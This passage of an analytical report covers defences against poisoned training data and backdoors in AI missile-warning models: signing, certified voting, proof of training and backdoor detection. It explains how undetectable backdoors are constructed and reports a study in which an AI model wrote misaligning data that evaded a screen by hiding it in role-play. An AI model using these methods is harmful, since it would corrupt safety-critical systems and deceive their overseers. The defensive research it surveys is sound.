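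False high-confidence warnings become more likely in a crisis. Barrett and colleagues quote Blair's account of Cold War practice, in which NORAD in effect gave equal weight to infrared satellites, radars and strategic intelligence, and positive indications from any two justified high confidence that an attack was under way. During a crisis, intelligence would already count as one positive indication, so a false indication from either type of sensor would be enough. In the example, that happens in about one check out of 500 instead of one in a million.

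The rule was partly reasonable, because an attack is more likely in a crisis and, by Bayes' theorem, officers should take that into account. But the rule gave tension between governments the same weight as a radar track, even though tension is not evidence that a particular reading is correct.

Blair also reported that NORAD was concerned enough about sabotage and jamming to treat an unexplained sensor outage in a crisis as a positive indication of attack. It is not publicly known whether any such rule still exists. If it does, an anomaly detector that automatically disconnected a suspect radar during a crisis could itself create the second indication of attack.

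## Can poisoned training data be kept out?

Poisoned training data can make a warning model misjudge a launch even when every live reading is accurate and correctly signed. An attacker may also poison the data to plant a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. Hershkovitz (2026) warns in *Data Poisoning Primer* that the effects of poisoning can stay hidden until a crisis. A warning model would be an extreme case, because a fault that appeared only during a large attack would not show up in daily use.

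### Too few real launches

No public document describes how anyone assembles training data for missile warning, so its contents can only be inferred. The archives must contain many false alarms, a modest number of test launches and space launches, and no large attack. The Space Force's monthly figures imply about 65 real events a year. That count may leave out some launches, but even ten times as many would be a small training set. By comparison, CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs that researchers often use for tests, has 5,000 training pictures of each kind of object.

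A small collection is easy to distort. Someone who relabelled ten launches as sunlight would change about 15 percent of a year's real examples.

To get more examples, developers can use foreign test launches, simulate attacks, or take data and models from allies, contractors and the public. All of these give outsiders some influence. Foreign governments decide how to fly their test missiles, so they partly control what the archive contains, and the sensor records of those flights would be authentic. The people who write a simulator decide what a simulated attack looks like.

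Training sets may also include public data. *AutoDetect* (Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues, 2025) reports that military developers are adopting the civilian practice of starting from public datasets and pretrained models, because working without them is very slow and sometimes impossible. The researchers, at the Dutch organisation TNO, study software that recognises vehicles in photographs. It is not publicly known whether developers of missile-warning software do the same.

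### The history of a missile that never flew

A simulated track does not come from a radar or satellite, so its provenance record can instead list the simulator's version and settings, the assumed missile design, the starting value of the random-number generator, and the person who ran the simulation. A signature on that list is evidence of how the track was made, but not that a real missile would look the same, because that depends on the intelligence estimates used in the simulator.

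Simulated data is in one respect easier to check than data from a real launch, because it can be generated again. Anyone with the same program, settings and starting value can rerun the simulation and compare hashes, as long as the software gives identical output every time. A mismatch would expose a change made after the first run. But if someone had tampered with the simulator itself, the second run would reproduce the tampering. A simulator written independently by another team would help, although engineers would have to decide which differences between the two mattered, and both teams might have used the same wrong estimate.

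The record should mark the track as simulated, but the mark must not be included in the model's input. If every attack in the training data is simulated and every quiet day is real, the model could learn to recognise the simulator instead of the attack, perhaps from trajectories that are slightly too smooth. It would then score almost perfectly on other simulated attacks and might miss a real one. This could happen without any malice. Engineers could test for it by simulating quiet days as well and checking whether the model raised an alarm.

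### What hashes stop and what they miss

The best-known demonstration that training data can be poisoned cheaply involved web images. Many large image datasets are only lists of links, and whoever trains a model downloads the images later. In 2023, researchers showed that some of the listed websites had expired, so anyone could buy their addresses and change what later users would download. The NSA and its partner agencies, summarising the research, report that controlling enough images to poison a dataset often cost about $1,000, and in some cases only $60.

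Hashes are a good defence against this. If the curator publishes a hash of each picture when adding it to the list, users can discard any download that no longer matches. Similarly, in a military archive, someone could edit a file after an analyst has approved it and before engineers train a model on it. Signing the approved version would expose the edit.

Labels need their own signatures, because an analyst usually adds the label after the sensor has made the reading. NSA and its partners recommend that whoever revises a dataset sign the revision. If an analyst later came under suspicion, investigators could use the signatures to find every label that analyst had changed.

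The 2023 research also found a weakness that hashes cannot fix. Wikipedia publishes copies of its pages at known times, so a malicious edit made shortly beforehand can be copied before volunteers remove it. The researchers estimated that attackers could poison up to 6.5 percent of Wikipedia this way. A hash of the copy would still match, because the copy already contained the false text when it was first hashed. The agencies suggest copying pages in random order or holding back new edits until someone has reviewed them. An early-warning archive would need a similar delay if engineers copied it on a fixed schedule for training.

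Signatures have the same limit. They do not expose a launch that an analyst mislabelled as sunlight before signing, a simulator built on a false assumption, or a foreign test flight staged to mislead. NSA and its partners also advise buyers to consider requiring suppliers to certify that their data and models are free from "known compromised data", but a supplier could truthfully certify this about a dataset whose poison nobody had found.

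### How much poison is enough?

Unchecked data is more dangerous if a small amount of poisoned data is enough to corrupt a model. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained language models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text to teach the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

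The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training text. Earlier studies usually measured poison as a share of the data, which made big datasets look safer than they were.

In fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, specialised dataset, the number of poisoned examples also mattered most. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference. In another experiment, continued training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor. Souly and colleagues tested only a few simple backdoors, and did not test whether backdoors from the first stage of training would survive the safety training that developers usually add later.

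The figure of 250 may not apply to a warning model. A network with billions of parameters can memorise a rare phrase, but software that classifies tracks may be thousands of times smaller and examine only a few dozen measurements. The trigger would also have to be physically possible and measurable by a sensor, unless the attacker could alter the live data too. Far fewer people can add to a classified archive than can publish a web page. But the scarcity of real launches helps an attacker. At 65 launches a year, an archive would take almost four years to collect 250, so far fewer than 250 false labels might do serious damage.

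An attack on a model trained on military images required poisoning a much larger share of the data. Liezenga and colleagues collected 1,456 images of cars, military trucks and tanks. They added a small coloured patch to some of the training images and relabelled them "military truck", so that the model would later classify anything with the patch as a military truck. The attack worked at most 10 percent of the time when they poisoned 20 percent of the training images, and up to 52 percent of the time when they poisoned 40 percent.

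By then, a test on correctly labelled images would have exposed the damage. On clean images, the models' F1 score, which combines precision and recall, had fallen from about 94 percent to between 62 and 77 percent. The models also often mistook vehicles without the patch for trucks, so the false labels may have mattered more than the patch.

These shares are far larger than 0.00016 percent, but the dataset was so small that 20 percent of it is fewer than 300 images and 40 percent is fewer than 600. The similarity to 250 documents is probably a coincidence, because the two studies used very different models and attacks. Still, defenders of a small archive should consider the number of poisoned examples as well as their percentage.

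### Screening before training

NSA and its partners recommend using anomaly detection to find and remove suspicious data before training. AutoDetect, the method that Liezenga and colleagues designed, does this for images with an autoencoder:

1. Engineers train the autoencoder on ordinary photographs, so that it becomes good at reconstructing natural scenes.
2. The autoencoder reconstructs each image under inspection, and the software measures the error at every pixel.
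3. The software averages the errors over every square of 25 by 25 pixels and keeps the highest average.
4. It flags the image if that average is unusually high compared with those from a small set of clean images.

A square containing an artificial patch tends to have a high reconstruction error. The clean set for the military images contained only 99 pictures, few enough for people to check by hand. The table gives each method's AUC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

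| Method | Military vehicles | Everyday photographs |
|---|---|---|
| AutoDetect | 0.941 | 0.965 |
| PAD, designed to locate patches | 0.902 | 0.633 |
| PaDiM, designed for factory inspection | 0.538 | 0.637 |

Three other factory-inspection methods scored about 0.5 on the everyday photographs. Liezenga and colleagues think these methods failed because they are designed for nearly identical images, like pictures of one product on an assembly line. Missile tracks may be more uniform than street scenes, so the methods might do better on a warning archive, but there is no public test of this.

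AutoDetect's performance depended on patch size. On everyday photographs, its AUC fell to 0.53 for patches 15 pixels wide and 0.50 for patches 10 pixels wide. Averaging over smaller squares raised the AUC for 15-pixel patches to 0.83, but a defender would not know in advance which square size to use. AutoDetect examines only the image, so it cannot detect a false label on an ordinary picture. Because half of the test images were poisoned, the scores are a poor guide to how many flags would be correct in an archive where poisoned images are rare.

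Removing unusual data would be particularly risky in early warning because real launches are unusual. With 1,200 false alarms for every real event, a screening program might delete the launches. Liezenga and colleagues similarly note that objects of interest in military imagery are often so rare that finding them already resembles anomaly detection. It would be safer to screen launches and false alarms separately, and to have someone investigate a suspicious launch record before removing it.

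Analysts could review by hand all 65 or so events labelled as launches each year. That would catch false alarms labelled as launches, but a launch labelled as a false alarm is more dangerous, and finding one would mean searching about 78,000 false alarms a year. Analysts could look for missing launches by comparing the archive with independent lists of space launches and announced missile tests, but a secret test might not be on any list.

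### Poison that passes, and clean data that strengthens it

An experiment from late 2026 gives a further reason not to rely on screening. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) instructed an AI model to write training data that would pass an automated screen but make a small research model misaligned, meaning that it behaved in harmful ways its developers did not intend. The AI model could practise against the screen, and with enough attempts it succeeded, mostly by hiding the bad behaviour in fiction and role-play.

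A contractor that supplies radar data might learn how to get poisoned data past the screen if it can submit data, find out whether it passed and try again. An operator could reduce this risk by keeping the screen secret and investigating rejected data before accepting more from the same supplier.

The other experiment concerns what happens after screening. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that poisoned data with little effect of its own can create a backdoor when combined with clean data. They worked mostly with language models, but also with a small network that recognises handwritten digits, which is closer to a sensor model. The poisoned examples were pictures of the digits 0 to 4 with a white mark in the corner and the false label "7". The researchers then tested whether the mark also made the network mistake other digits for 7s.

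| Clean data added | Other digits with the mark that the network called 7 |
|---|---|
| None | 9.8% |
| Digits 0 to 4 without the mark | 60.5% |
| The same number of other digits | 6.2% |

The likely explanation is that the digits 0 to 4 originally always appeared with the mark, so the network could have learned to link the label "7" to either their shapes or the mark. The clean pictures showed the same shapes with correct labels, so only the mark still predicted "7" for those digits.

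This result complicates the advice from NSA and its partners, who suggest adding clean data to outnumber a small amount of poison. That may still work in many cases, but it can backfire if the clean examples closely resemble the poisoned ones but lack the trigger. Clarke and colleagues used small models and poison they made themselves, so it is unclear how common the effect is elsewhere.

A warning centre should test a model trained on the exact mixture of data it plans to use, because data from an ally might look harmless when screened alone, yet create a backdoor when mixed with the centre's own records. The trigger could be a quirk of the ally's data, such as the way the ally rounds numbers. Clarke and colleagues suggest standardising such features before mixing data from different sources, but they have not tested this.

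### A vote that limits the damage

NSA and its partners also recommend combining several models, because poison may affect only some of them. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, turned this idea into a certified defence, which is a method with a mathematical proof that a certain amount of poison cannot change an answer. It has three steps:

1. Compute a number from each training example and use it to assign the example to one of *k* groups. The number depends only on that example, so adding or removing others never moves it to a different group.
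2. Train a separate model on each group. Training must give the same result whenever the data is the same, so the software sorts the examples and fixes all random choices.
3. Give each new reading to all *k* models and accept the most popular answer.

Adding or removing one training example changes one group, so it affects one model and at most one vote. If that vote moves from the leading answer to the runner-up, the lead shrinks by two. With *n*₁ votes for the leader and *n*₂ for the runner-up, the answer is therefore certain to survive

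*ρ* = (*n*₁ − *n*₂ − *t*) / 2, rounded down,

additions or removals. Here *t* is 0 if the leader would win a tie and 1 if the runner-up would.

Suppose 250 models examine a track, and 160 classify it as a missile, 60 as sunlight and 30 as a sensor fault. If an attacker moved 50 votes from "missile" to "sunlight", the two would tie at 110. The result would therefore still be "missile" after 50 changed votes if "missile" wins ties. If "sunlight" wins ties, the result would stay the same after at most 49 changes, which would leave the vote at 111 to 109.

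Altering an example counts as two changes because it is the same as removing the old version and adding a new one, possibly in a different group. The same vote would therefore survive only 24 or 25 altered examples.

The proof does not depend on what the poisoned examples look like. It holds even if they pass every screen and the attacker knows exactly how the system works and aims each one at a different model. Anomaly detection cannot offer such a guarantee.

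### The cost in accuracy

Each model learns from only a small part of the data, which makes it less accurate, and voting makes up for only some of the loss. The table's last column gives the number of additions or removals at which half of the test images are still both correctly classified and certified.

| Test images | Groups | Accuracy | Changes survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,200 | 96% | 448 |
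| Handwritten digits | 3,000 | 93% | 509 |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 89% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 56% | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 50 | 70% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 250 | 56% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 1,000 | 45% | None |

The guarantee can never exceed half the number of groups, so adding groups can raise it in principle. But the guarantee also depends on the models agreeing with each other, and less accurate models agree less. For the photographs, increasing the number of groups from 50 to 250 reduced both accuracy and protection. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) found that adding groups also reduced accuracy in models that learn from networks of linked data, though extra training steps recovered much of the loss.

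Splitting a warning archive among many models would probably make them much less accurate. Ten years of data at 65 launches a year would give each of 50 models about 13 launches to train on, and each of 250 models only two or three.

Computing time is a smaller problem. In *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Wang and Feizi (2023) used smaller models for smaller groups and tested them on 1.28 million images. Training 3 to 16 of these models took about three to four hours, compared with 5.3 hours for one large model. Classifying a new image took roughly two to eight times as long as with the large model, but at most about 2.4 milliseconds.

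Protection reduces accuracy much less if only the labels are in doubt. In a second version of the method, every model learns from all the images without their labels, and only the labels are divided among the groups. With 250 groups, this version classified 90 percent of the CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, and half of them were still classified correctly despite 124 false labels. With 1,000 groups, accuracy was 89 percent, and half were still classified correctly despite 392 false labels.

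This version could work well with provenance records. If signatures showed that nobody had altered or added any readings, an attacker could still corrupt the labels, but the vote would limit the damage. The guarantee would not apply if some signed readings were poisoned.

Researchers have improved on the original certificates. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) obtains larger guarantees by using each example in several overlapping groups. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) uses information about the individual models, whereas Levine and Feizi had to assume that one false label could always flip a model's vote. It obtains stronger guarantees against false labels when the data is split into few groups, which would help when data is scarce, but its exact calculations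 apply only to very wide networks.

General guarantees may not get much better than those voting already provides. According to *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), voting is within a constant factor of the best possible defence if the paper's unproved conjecture is true and the models learn as much as possible from little data.

In practice, a vote among several models may withstand more poisoned data than it can be certified to withstand. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) tested an existing attack that manipulated 10 percent of a language model's fine-tuning data. The attack succeeded 9 to 47 percent of the time against a single model, but less than 3 percent against a vote of 20 models. A vote of that size can never be certified against more than ten changes to the training data. However, an attack designed to defeat the vote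 might have succeeded more often.

### What the certificate leaves out

The certificate guarantees that an answer is stable, but the answer can still be wrong. If 160 models classify a missile as sunlight and 60 classify it correctly, the wrong answer gets the same certificate as a correct answer with the same vote split.

The size of the guarantee also varies from one reading to the next. Models may agree almost unanimously about an ordinary test launch but split over a large attack, because the archive contains nothing like it, so the protection might be weakest when it is most needed. The software could at least show immediately how close the vote was, so officers would know not to rely heavily on the answer.

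The certificate is also weak because it counts individual examples, and an attacker may be able to corrupt thousands at once. One tampered simulator could produce more false tracks than any certificate covers. Engineers could respond by grouping data by source and training one model for each simulator, sensor network or ally. A corrupted source would then control only one vote, however much data it supplied, and signatures would stop it from adding data under another source's name. With seven sources and a vote of six to one, corrupting any two sources would not change the answer. However, each model would be trained on only one source's data, and two allies that had bought the same simulator would not be independent sources.

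Wang and Feizi mention a related method that groups data by when it was collected. It protects against poisoning that starts late or lasts only a short time, so it might suit an archive that grows over decades.

The certificate does not cover changes to live data either. Wang and Feizi point out that it protects against backdoors only if the trigger would not fool models trained on clean data. A decoy that fools such models would still mislead the vote.

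The proof also fails if the models share something the attacker has poisoned. If engineers start all 250 models from the same pretrained network, a backdoor in that network could change every vote at once. Dividing the warning archive into groups would not help, because the poison would be in someone else's training data, which the engineers may never have seen.

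## What can be verified once a model has been trained?

A warning centre that receives a trained model from a contractor may want to know whether the contractor used the data it declared and whether the model contains a backdoor. These are separate questions, because a model trained exactly as declared can have a backdoor if someone poisoned the declared data, and a model trained on undeclared data can be harmless.

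In model signing, the contractor signs a list of hashes of the model's files. This makes it possible to detect changes made to the files after signing, but not before it. The list should include a version number so that nobody can pass off an old version with a known flaw as the current one.

### Checking a training run without repeating all of it

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, propose a set of checks called proof of training data. The trainer gives a verifier the data, the code and settings, and a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at regular intervals during training. The verifier could repeat the whole run, but for a large model that would cost as much as the original, and small differences between computers would prevent an exact match. The proposal is cheaper:

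1. Before training, the trainer hashes every example and combines the hashes with a chosen number *r* to get a seed, H(H(*d*₁), H(*d*₂), …, H(*d*ₙ), *r*). A public procedure turns the seed into the model's random starting weights and the order of the data.
2. The trainer saves a checkpoint after each segment of the data.
3. The verifier recalculates the seed and checks that the starting weights and data order follow from it.
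4. The verifier tests whether each checkpoint has partly memorised the data that the trainer says it has just processed. Memorisation of an example is the model's average error on examples kept out of training, minus its error on that example. It usually peaks immediately after training on the example.
5. The verifier looks for unusually large changes in the weights between checkpoints, then re-runs the suspicious segments and compares the results.

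The seed prevents a dishonest trainer from working backwards from the finished model, either by choosing "random" starting weights close to it or by designing false data that pushes the weights towards it. With the seed, changing a single bit of one example produces a completely different data order, which would not match the checkpoints.

Choi and Shavit's team tested the checks mainly on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, saving a checkpoint every 1,000 steps for 18,000 steps.

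| False declaration | What exposed it |
|---|---|
| Joining checkpoints from two different runs | A jump in the weights, and no memory of data from before the join |
| Inventing checkpoints between two real ones | No memorisation of the declared data |
| Skipping 5 percent or more of a segment's data | Too many examples with little sign of memorisation |
| Adding undeclared data to one segment | An unusual change in the weights, confirmed by re-running the segment |

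Running the new tests on 1 percent of the data takes about 1.3 percent as much computing as the original training. Re-running segments requires additional computing.

Undeclared additions to the training data are the hardest to catch, because the verifier cannot test for memorisation of examples it has never seen. Suppose a run has 18 segments and the verifier re-runs three at random. The verifier has a 90 percent chance of picking at least one altered segment if the trainer added data to nine, but only a 17 percent chance if the trainer added data to one. A large addition also leaves a visible jump in the weights, but a small one may not, and a trainer could disguise the jump by skipping an equal amount of declared data.

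Choi and colleagues concede that their method cannot yet detect inserted backdoors or small direct changes to the weights. This is a serious gap, since a few hundred poisoned examples can be enough to plant a backdoor. They also describe the checks as heuristics, with no proof that they catch every forgery.

A warning model may be small enough for the verifier to repeat the whole training run, which would avoid the sampling problem. If the software gave identical results each time, even a small addition to the training data would show up as a mismatch. The memorisation test might work less well, because most of the evidence for it comes from language models that saw their data about once, while developers with few real launches would probably train on the same examples many times.

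### Keeping the training data secret

The verifier in this scheme sees the data, the code and the weights, which a contractor or an ally may refuse to reveal. Attested hardware is one way to address this problem. A protected processor runs the training program, hashes the program and the data it loads, and signs those hashes together with the hash of the finished model. The verifier receives the signed hashes without seeing the data.

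Because the processor runs ordinary training code, this should slow training far less than a cryptographic proof would. But the verifier has to trust the chip's manufacturer and assume that nobody has extracted the chip's key. In 2025, academic researchers used an attack called TEE.fail to extract secret keys, including attestation keys, from modern processors by attaching cheap equipment to a server's memory. A contractor training a model in its own building would have the physical access such an attack needs, so the machine would be safer in a building the government controls.

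Zero-knowledge proofs rely on mathematics instead of a trusted chip. They let someone prove a statement to a verifier without revealing the private information behind it. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, a system in which the developer commits to a dataset and a set of weights, then proves that training on the dataset produced the weights. Auditors can later ask for calculations on the hidden data or weights. An ally might use this to prove how many launches its dataset contains without disclosing any of them.

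The main difficulty is the amount of computation required, because the proof has to cover the arithmetic of every training step. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier systems and presents one that needs less computation but proves less. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a method that reduces the computation by adjusting only a small set of parameters.

| System | What it proves | Reported scale and cost |
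|---|---|---|
| Early practical protocols | Complete training | Very simple models, such as logistic regression |
| Kaizen | Complete training | VGG-11, an image network; about 15 minutes per step |
| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* | Fine-tuning of a small set of parameters | 17 to 31 seconds per step |
| zkLLMPoT | The finished model's score on a test | 13 billion parameters; 131 seconds for the main operations |

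At Kaizen's speed, proving a run of 18,000 steps would take about six months. Proving 10,000 steps of fine-tuning at 17 seconds each would take about two days, and the verifier could check the final proof in a fifth of a second.

zkLLMPoT proves a model's test score but nothing about its training data, so the figure of 13 billion parameters can easily mislead. The developer first commits to the weights, the auditor then chooses the test questions, and the developer proves how well the committed model scored. This order prevents the developer from adjusting the model to suit the test. A government could use a similar method to test a contractor's secret model, but it would have to show the contractor the test data, which might be classified. The test would also miss a backdoor if it did not include the backdoor's trigger.

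### Searching for a backdoor

The largest public test of backdoor detectors is TrojAI, which IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, started in 2020. Research teams built detectors, and evaluators ran them on hidden collections of clean and backdoored models. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for models that classified images, located objects in them, processed language, played simple games and detected malicious software.

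The teams settled on two main methods. Trigger reconstruction searches for a small change to the input that makes a model give the same wrong answer in many cases. For a track classifier, this might be a slight change in speed and brightness that makes it label almost every missile as "sunlight". Weight analysis trains a second model on the weights of many networks known to be clean or backdoored, then uses it to classify new networks without running them on any inputs.

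The table compares the best trigger-reconstruction score in each round with the score from a simple form of weight analysis. The scores are AUCs, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. A dash means the weight-analysis experiment did not include that round.

| Models tested | Trigger reconstruction | Weight analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Object detection, 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Image classification, 2022 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
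| Object detection, 2023 | 0.93 | 0.52 |
| Game playing, 2023 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Game playing with random layouts, 2023 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| Network traffic, 2024 | 0.71 | – |
| Language models, 2024 | 1.00 | – |

The perfect score on language models depended on backdoors that nearly always worked. Evaluators later tested the four best detectors on 12 models whose triggers succeeded less than 95 percent of the time. The results varied widely, and the worst was close to random guessing. An attacker might accept a less reliable backdoor to avoid detection. In an earlier round with question-answering models, however, weaker backdoors lowered the detectors' AUC by a median of less than 0.05.

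Detectors often did poorly on unfamiliar models. When evaluators swapped detectors among three image-classification rounds, one team's detector did well on the round it was built for and poorly on the rounds before and after it. Some teams' later detectors transferred better, but adapting a method from images to language still took a lot of work. Many detectors were also very sensitive to training settings, such as how fast a model learned.

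A warning centre would therefore need to develop and test detectors on its own kind of model. This may be feasible if the models are small. In one experiment with small image classifiers, weight analysis reached an AUC above 0.95 after training on only 20 example models. It also did well when the hidden models had a different trigger from the examples, but the experiment included only two triggers, a checkerboard and a watermark.

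Models that no one has tampered with can still contain what Reese and colleagues call "natural" trojans. A model that has seen cows only on grass may treat grass as evidence of a cow. A warning model that had seen launches only from known bases might likewise learn to dismiss launches from anywhere else. If a detector flagged this model, the cause would not be sabotage, but an adversary could still exploit the weakness.

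According to the TrojAI report, removing a backdoor without damaging the model's normal performance remains an unsolved problem. A centre that finds a backdoor would do better to replace the model than to repair it, since a repair might leave some of the backdoor in place.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better detectors cannot catch every backdoor. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, there are some backdoors for which no efficient test can distinguish the backdoored models from honestly trained ones noticeably better than guessing. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size.

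An attacker can plant a backdoor in any model, and testers cannot detect it if they can only submit inputs and observe the answers. The backdoor is a hidden signature check that treats part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the check overrides the model's answer. Testers without the private key cannot find an input that triggers the override because they would have to forge a signature. The proof assumes only that there are one-way functions, which are easy to calculate but hard to reverse. However, someone who could inspect the model's weights might notice the signature check.

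Another construction stays hidden even from someone with all the weights and training data. It uses a network with one hidden layer, which classifies an input *x* by the sign of

Σ *w*ᵢ cos(2π(*g*ᵢ·*x* + *b*ᵢ)).

An honest trainer draws the numbers in each *g*ᵢ at random from a bell curve. The attacker draws them so that, for a secret input change *k*, every *g*ᵢ·*k* is close to a whole number plus one half. Adding *k* to any input then shifts every cosine term by about half a cycle, which reverses its sign because cos(*θ* + π) = −cos *θ*. The classification therefore flips between "missile" and "not a missile".

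Detecting the altered numbers would require solving lattice problems that cryptographers believe are intractable. A related backdoor, for networks that use a more common type of unit, the ReLU, relies on the difficulty of finding a faint pattern in random data. The new ML-DSA signatures on the sensor data also depend on hard lattice problems, so a mathematical advance that exposed the first backdoor might weaken those signatures too.

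The attacker in this construction can use exactly the declared data and algorithm and falsify only the random numbers, so a proof of training that did not cover those numbers would miss the backdoor. The buyer can prevent this by supplying the random numbers, or by having several parties generate them jointly. The seed in Choi and colleagues' scheme should also help, because the trainer can choose among only about 4.3 billion values of *r*, far too few to find suitable starting weights by luck.

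### How far the theorem reaches

Some backdoors remain detectable despite the theorem, and TrojAI's detectors found many. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) notes that the versions hidden from full inspection cover only networks with one hidden layer. It also calls the lattice backdoor weak, because people without the key can efficiently find misleading inputs that work even better.

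They then prove a stronger result for some deep networks. The backdoored and honest models are so similar statistically that even a tester with unlimited computing power could do little better than guessing which is which. The secret is a fixed pattern that the attacker can add to any input while barely changing the model's output, so two very different inputs can produce nearly the same result. The proof requires a random first layer that compresses the input and stays fixed during training, and later layers that roughly preserve differences. It is not publicly known whether any warning model has this design. An attacker would also need the altered reading to describe something useful, such as a missile, and adding a fixed pattern may not achieve that.

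Attackers who can only poison training labels have less power. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) argues that if ordinary training can learn a trigger rule from labelled examples, a defender with an equal number of similar examples can learn it by running the same training, so a rule too hard for the defender to learn is also too hard for the attacker to plant. In experiments on language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, as a simple secret rule became easier to plant, it also became easier to reconstruct, while neither the attacker nor the defender could get a model to learn a cryptographically hard rule.

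This result is encouraging for a centre that controls its own training and worries mainly about false labels. But the defender needs labelled examples of the trigger, which a warning centre might not get until an attack has begun. Kaneko also excludes attackers who alter the weights, tamper with the random numbers or design special training inputs around the trigger, so the result does not contradict the 2022 theorem.

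### Neutralising a backdoor without finding it

A centre that cannot rule out a backdoor can try to disable it, most obviously by training the delivered model further on trusted data. Goldwasser and Kim's team proved that this can fail completely, because an attacker can convert any network into a slightly larger one that gives the same answers and does not change under gradient descent, the usual training method.

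One proposed defense is to add random noise to each input several times and average the model's answers. This protects against triggers smaller than a chosen limit, but more noise makes the model less accurate. An attacker who knows the limit can design a larger trigger. In early warning, physics might help, because a missile can change its speed or brightness only so much.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, prove that defenders can sometimes weaken or remove a backdoor without detecting it. Their techniques draw on random self-reducibility, which means finding the answer for one input from the answers for random inputs. Suppose the correct answer *f*(*x*) is a weighted sum of the readings. Then, for any random *r*,

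*f*(*x*) = *f*(*x* + *r*) − *f*(*r*).

The defender runs the model on *x* + *r* and on *r*, but never on *x* itself. If *r* varies widely enough, each input looks random, so a trigger in *x* does not reach the model intact. If the model is wrong on 1 percent of random inputs, the combined answer would be wrong at most 2 percent of the time, and repeating the calculation with new random values would reduce the error further.

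The method does not require access to the weights, and its guarantee depends on the structure of the correct answers, which the attacker cannot change. But whether a track is a missile or sunlight is not a weighted sum of the track's features, and nobody has publicly shown that this decision has any other suitable structure. The method may suit calculations with known physical rules better, such as how a small change in speed moves the predicted point of impact.

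### Sound training on unsound data

Even a perfect proof of training shows only that a specific procedure produced a specific model from a specific dataset. Neither this proof nor a signature on the archive would reveal launches that an analyst had already mislabelled.

If someone discovered the false labels later, the centre could use the proof to identify and withdraw every model trained on that archive, and to rule out other datasets as the source of the problem. Hershkovitz notes that without such a proof, an audit of the finished model is expensive and may miss small but well-placed distortions.

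A signature, a proof of training or a backdoor scan applies to one set of weights, so it no longer covers the model after even a single update. If a centre retrained its model every month, the proof for December would have to show that training started from November's verified model and used only December's declared data. If one month's proof were missing, every later version would have an unverified change in its history. The centre would also have to repeat the backdoor scan after each retraining, because the new data might contain a new trigger.

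Choi and colleagues' scheme can handle updates in batches by calculating a new seed from each batch. The batches must be large, because a trainer could try every order of a small one. Five examples have only 120 possible orders. The scheme does not work for a model that learns continuously from live readings, since nobody can commit to data that does not exist yet.

A warning centre could keep the model in use unchanged, train its replacement separately, and switch only after the replacement had passed every check. Updating less often would make this easier, but the centre would then rely for longer on a model that had not been trained on data from an adversary's newest missile.

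## What do armed forces require, and what can outsiders check?

The Defense Innovation Unit's *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, a solicitation that closed on 24 September 2026, is perhaps the clearest recent public account of what the Pentagon wants from software that recognises missile threats. The unit, which buys commercial technology for the armed forces, asked companies for a prototype that combines satellite images, radar feeds, video and classified intelligence reports. The solicitation does not mention nuclear warning, so the product may be used for something else, but it would combine data from different sensors, as nuclear warning systems do.

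| Requirement | What the solicitation does not define |
|---|---|
| Data provenance in every output | Whether anyone must sign the records, whether they begin at the sensor, and whether they cover discarded tracks |
| Confidence scores | What a score means and how to test it |
| Transparent reasoning | Whether an explanation has to match the calculation the software performed |
| "High-confidence" alerts from degraded data | How confident, and how degraded |
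| Documentation of models, training data and test data | How much detail, and what would disqualify a product |
| Results within five seconds of the data's arrival, ideally two | Nothing important |

The solicitation gives a number for speed but not for accuracy. Companies earn credit for "significant" improvements in accuracy, but there is no stated maximum rate of false alarms or missed launches. Such limits may exist but not be public, because companies that pass the first round receive further details.

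The requirement does not define the confidence score, so two vendors could both meet it while one displayed "90 percent" and the other "1 percent" for the same track. The usual test is calibration, which means that about nine in ten alerts with a score of 90 percent turn out to be right. Suppose engineers train a model on equal numbers of launches and false alarms, and it gives a track a calibrated score of 90 percent. The evidence then favours a launch by nine to one. The Space Force's real traffic has about 1,200 false alarms for every real event, so the same evidence there makes the chance of a launch 9 in 1,209, or less than 1 percent.

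The software has to cope with bursts of up to five gigabytes a minute, roughly 200 times the normal flow. A large attack would presumably cause such a burst, yet proof that the software stays fast and stable during one is optional. Automated retraining is also optional, although each retrained version would need a new training proof and a new backdoor scan. Alerts may go to an analyst who decides, to a person who supervises, or straight into an "automated" workflow, which could point a radar at a suspicious object or do something far more consequential.

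### Advice, rules and overdue reports

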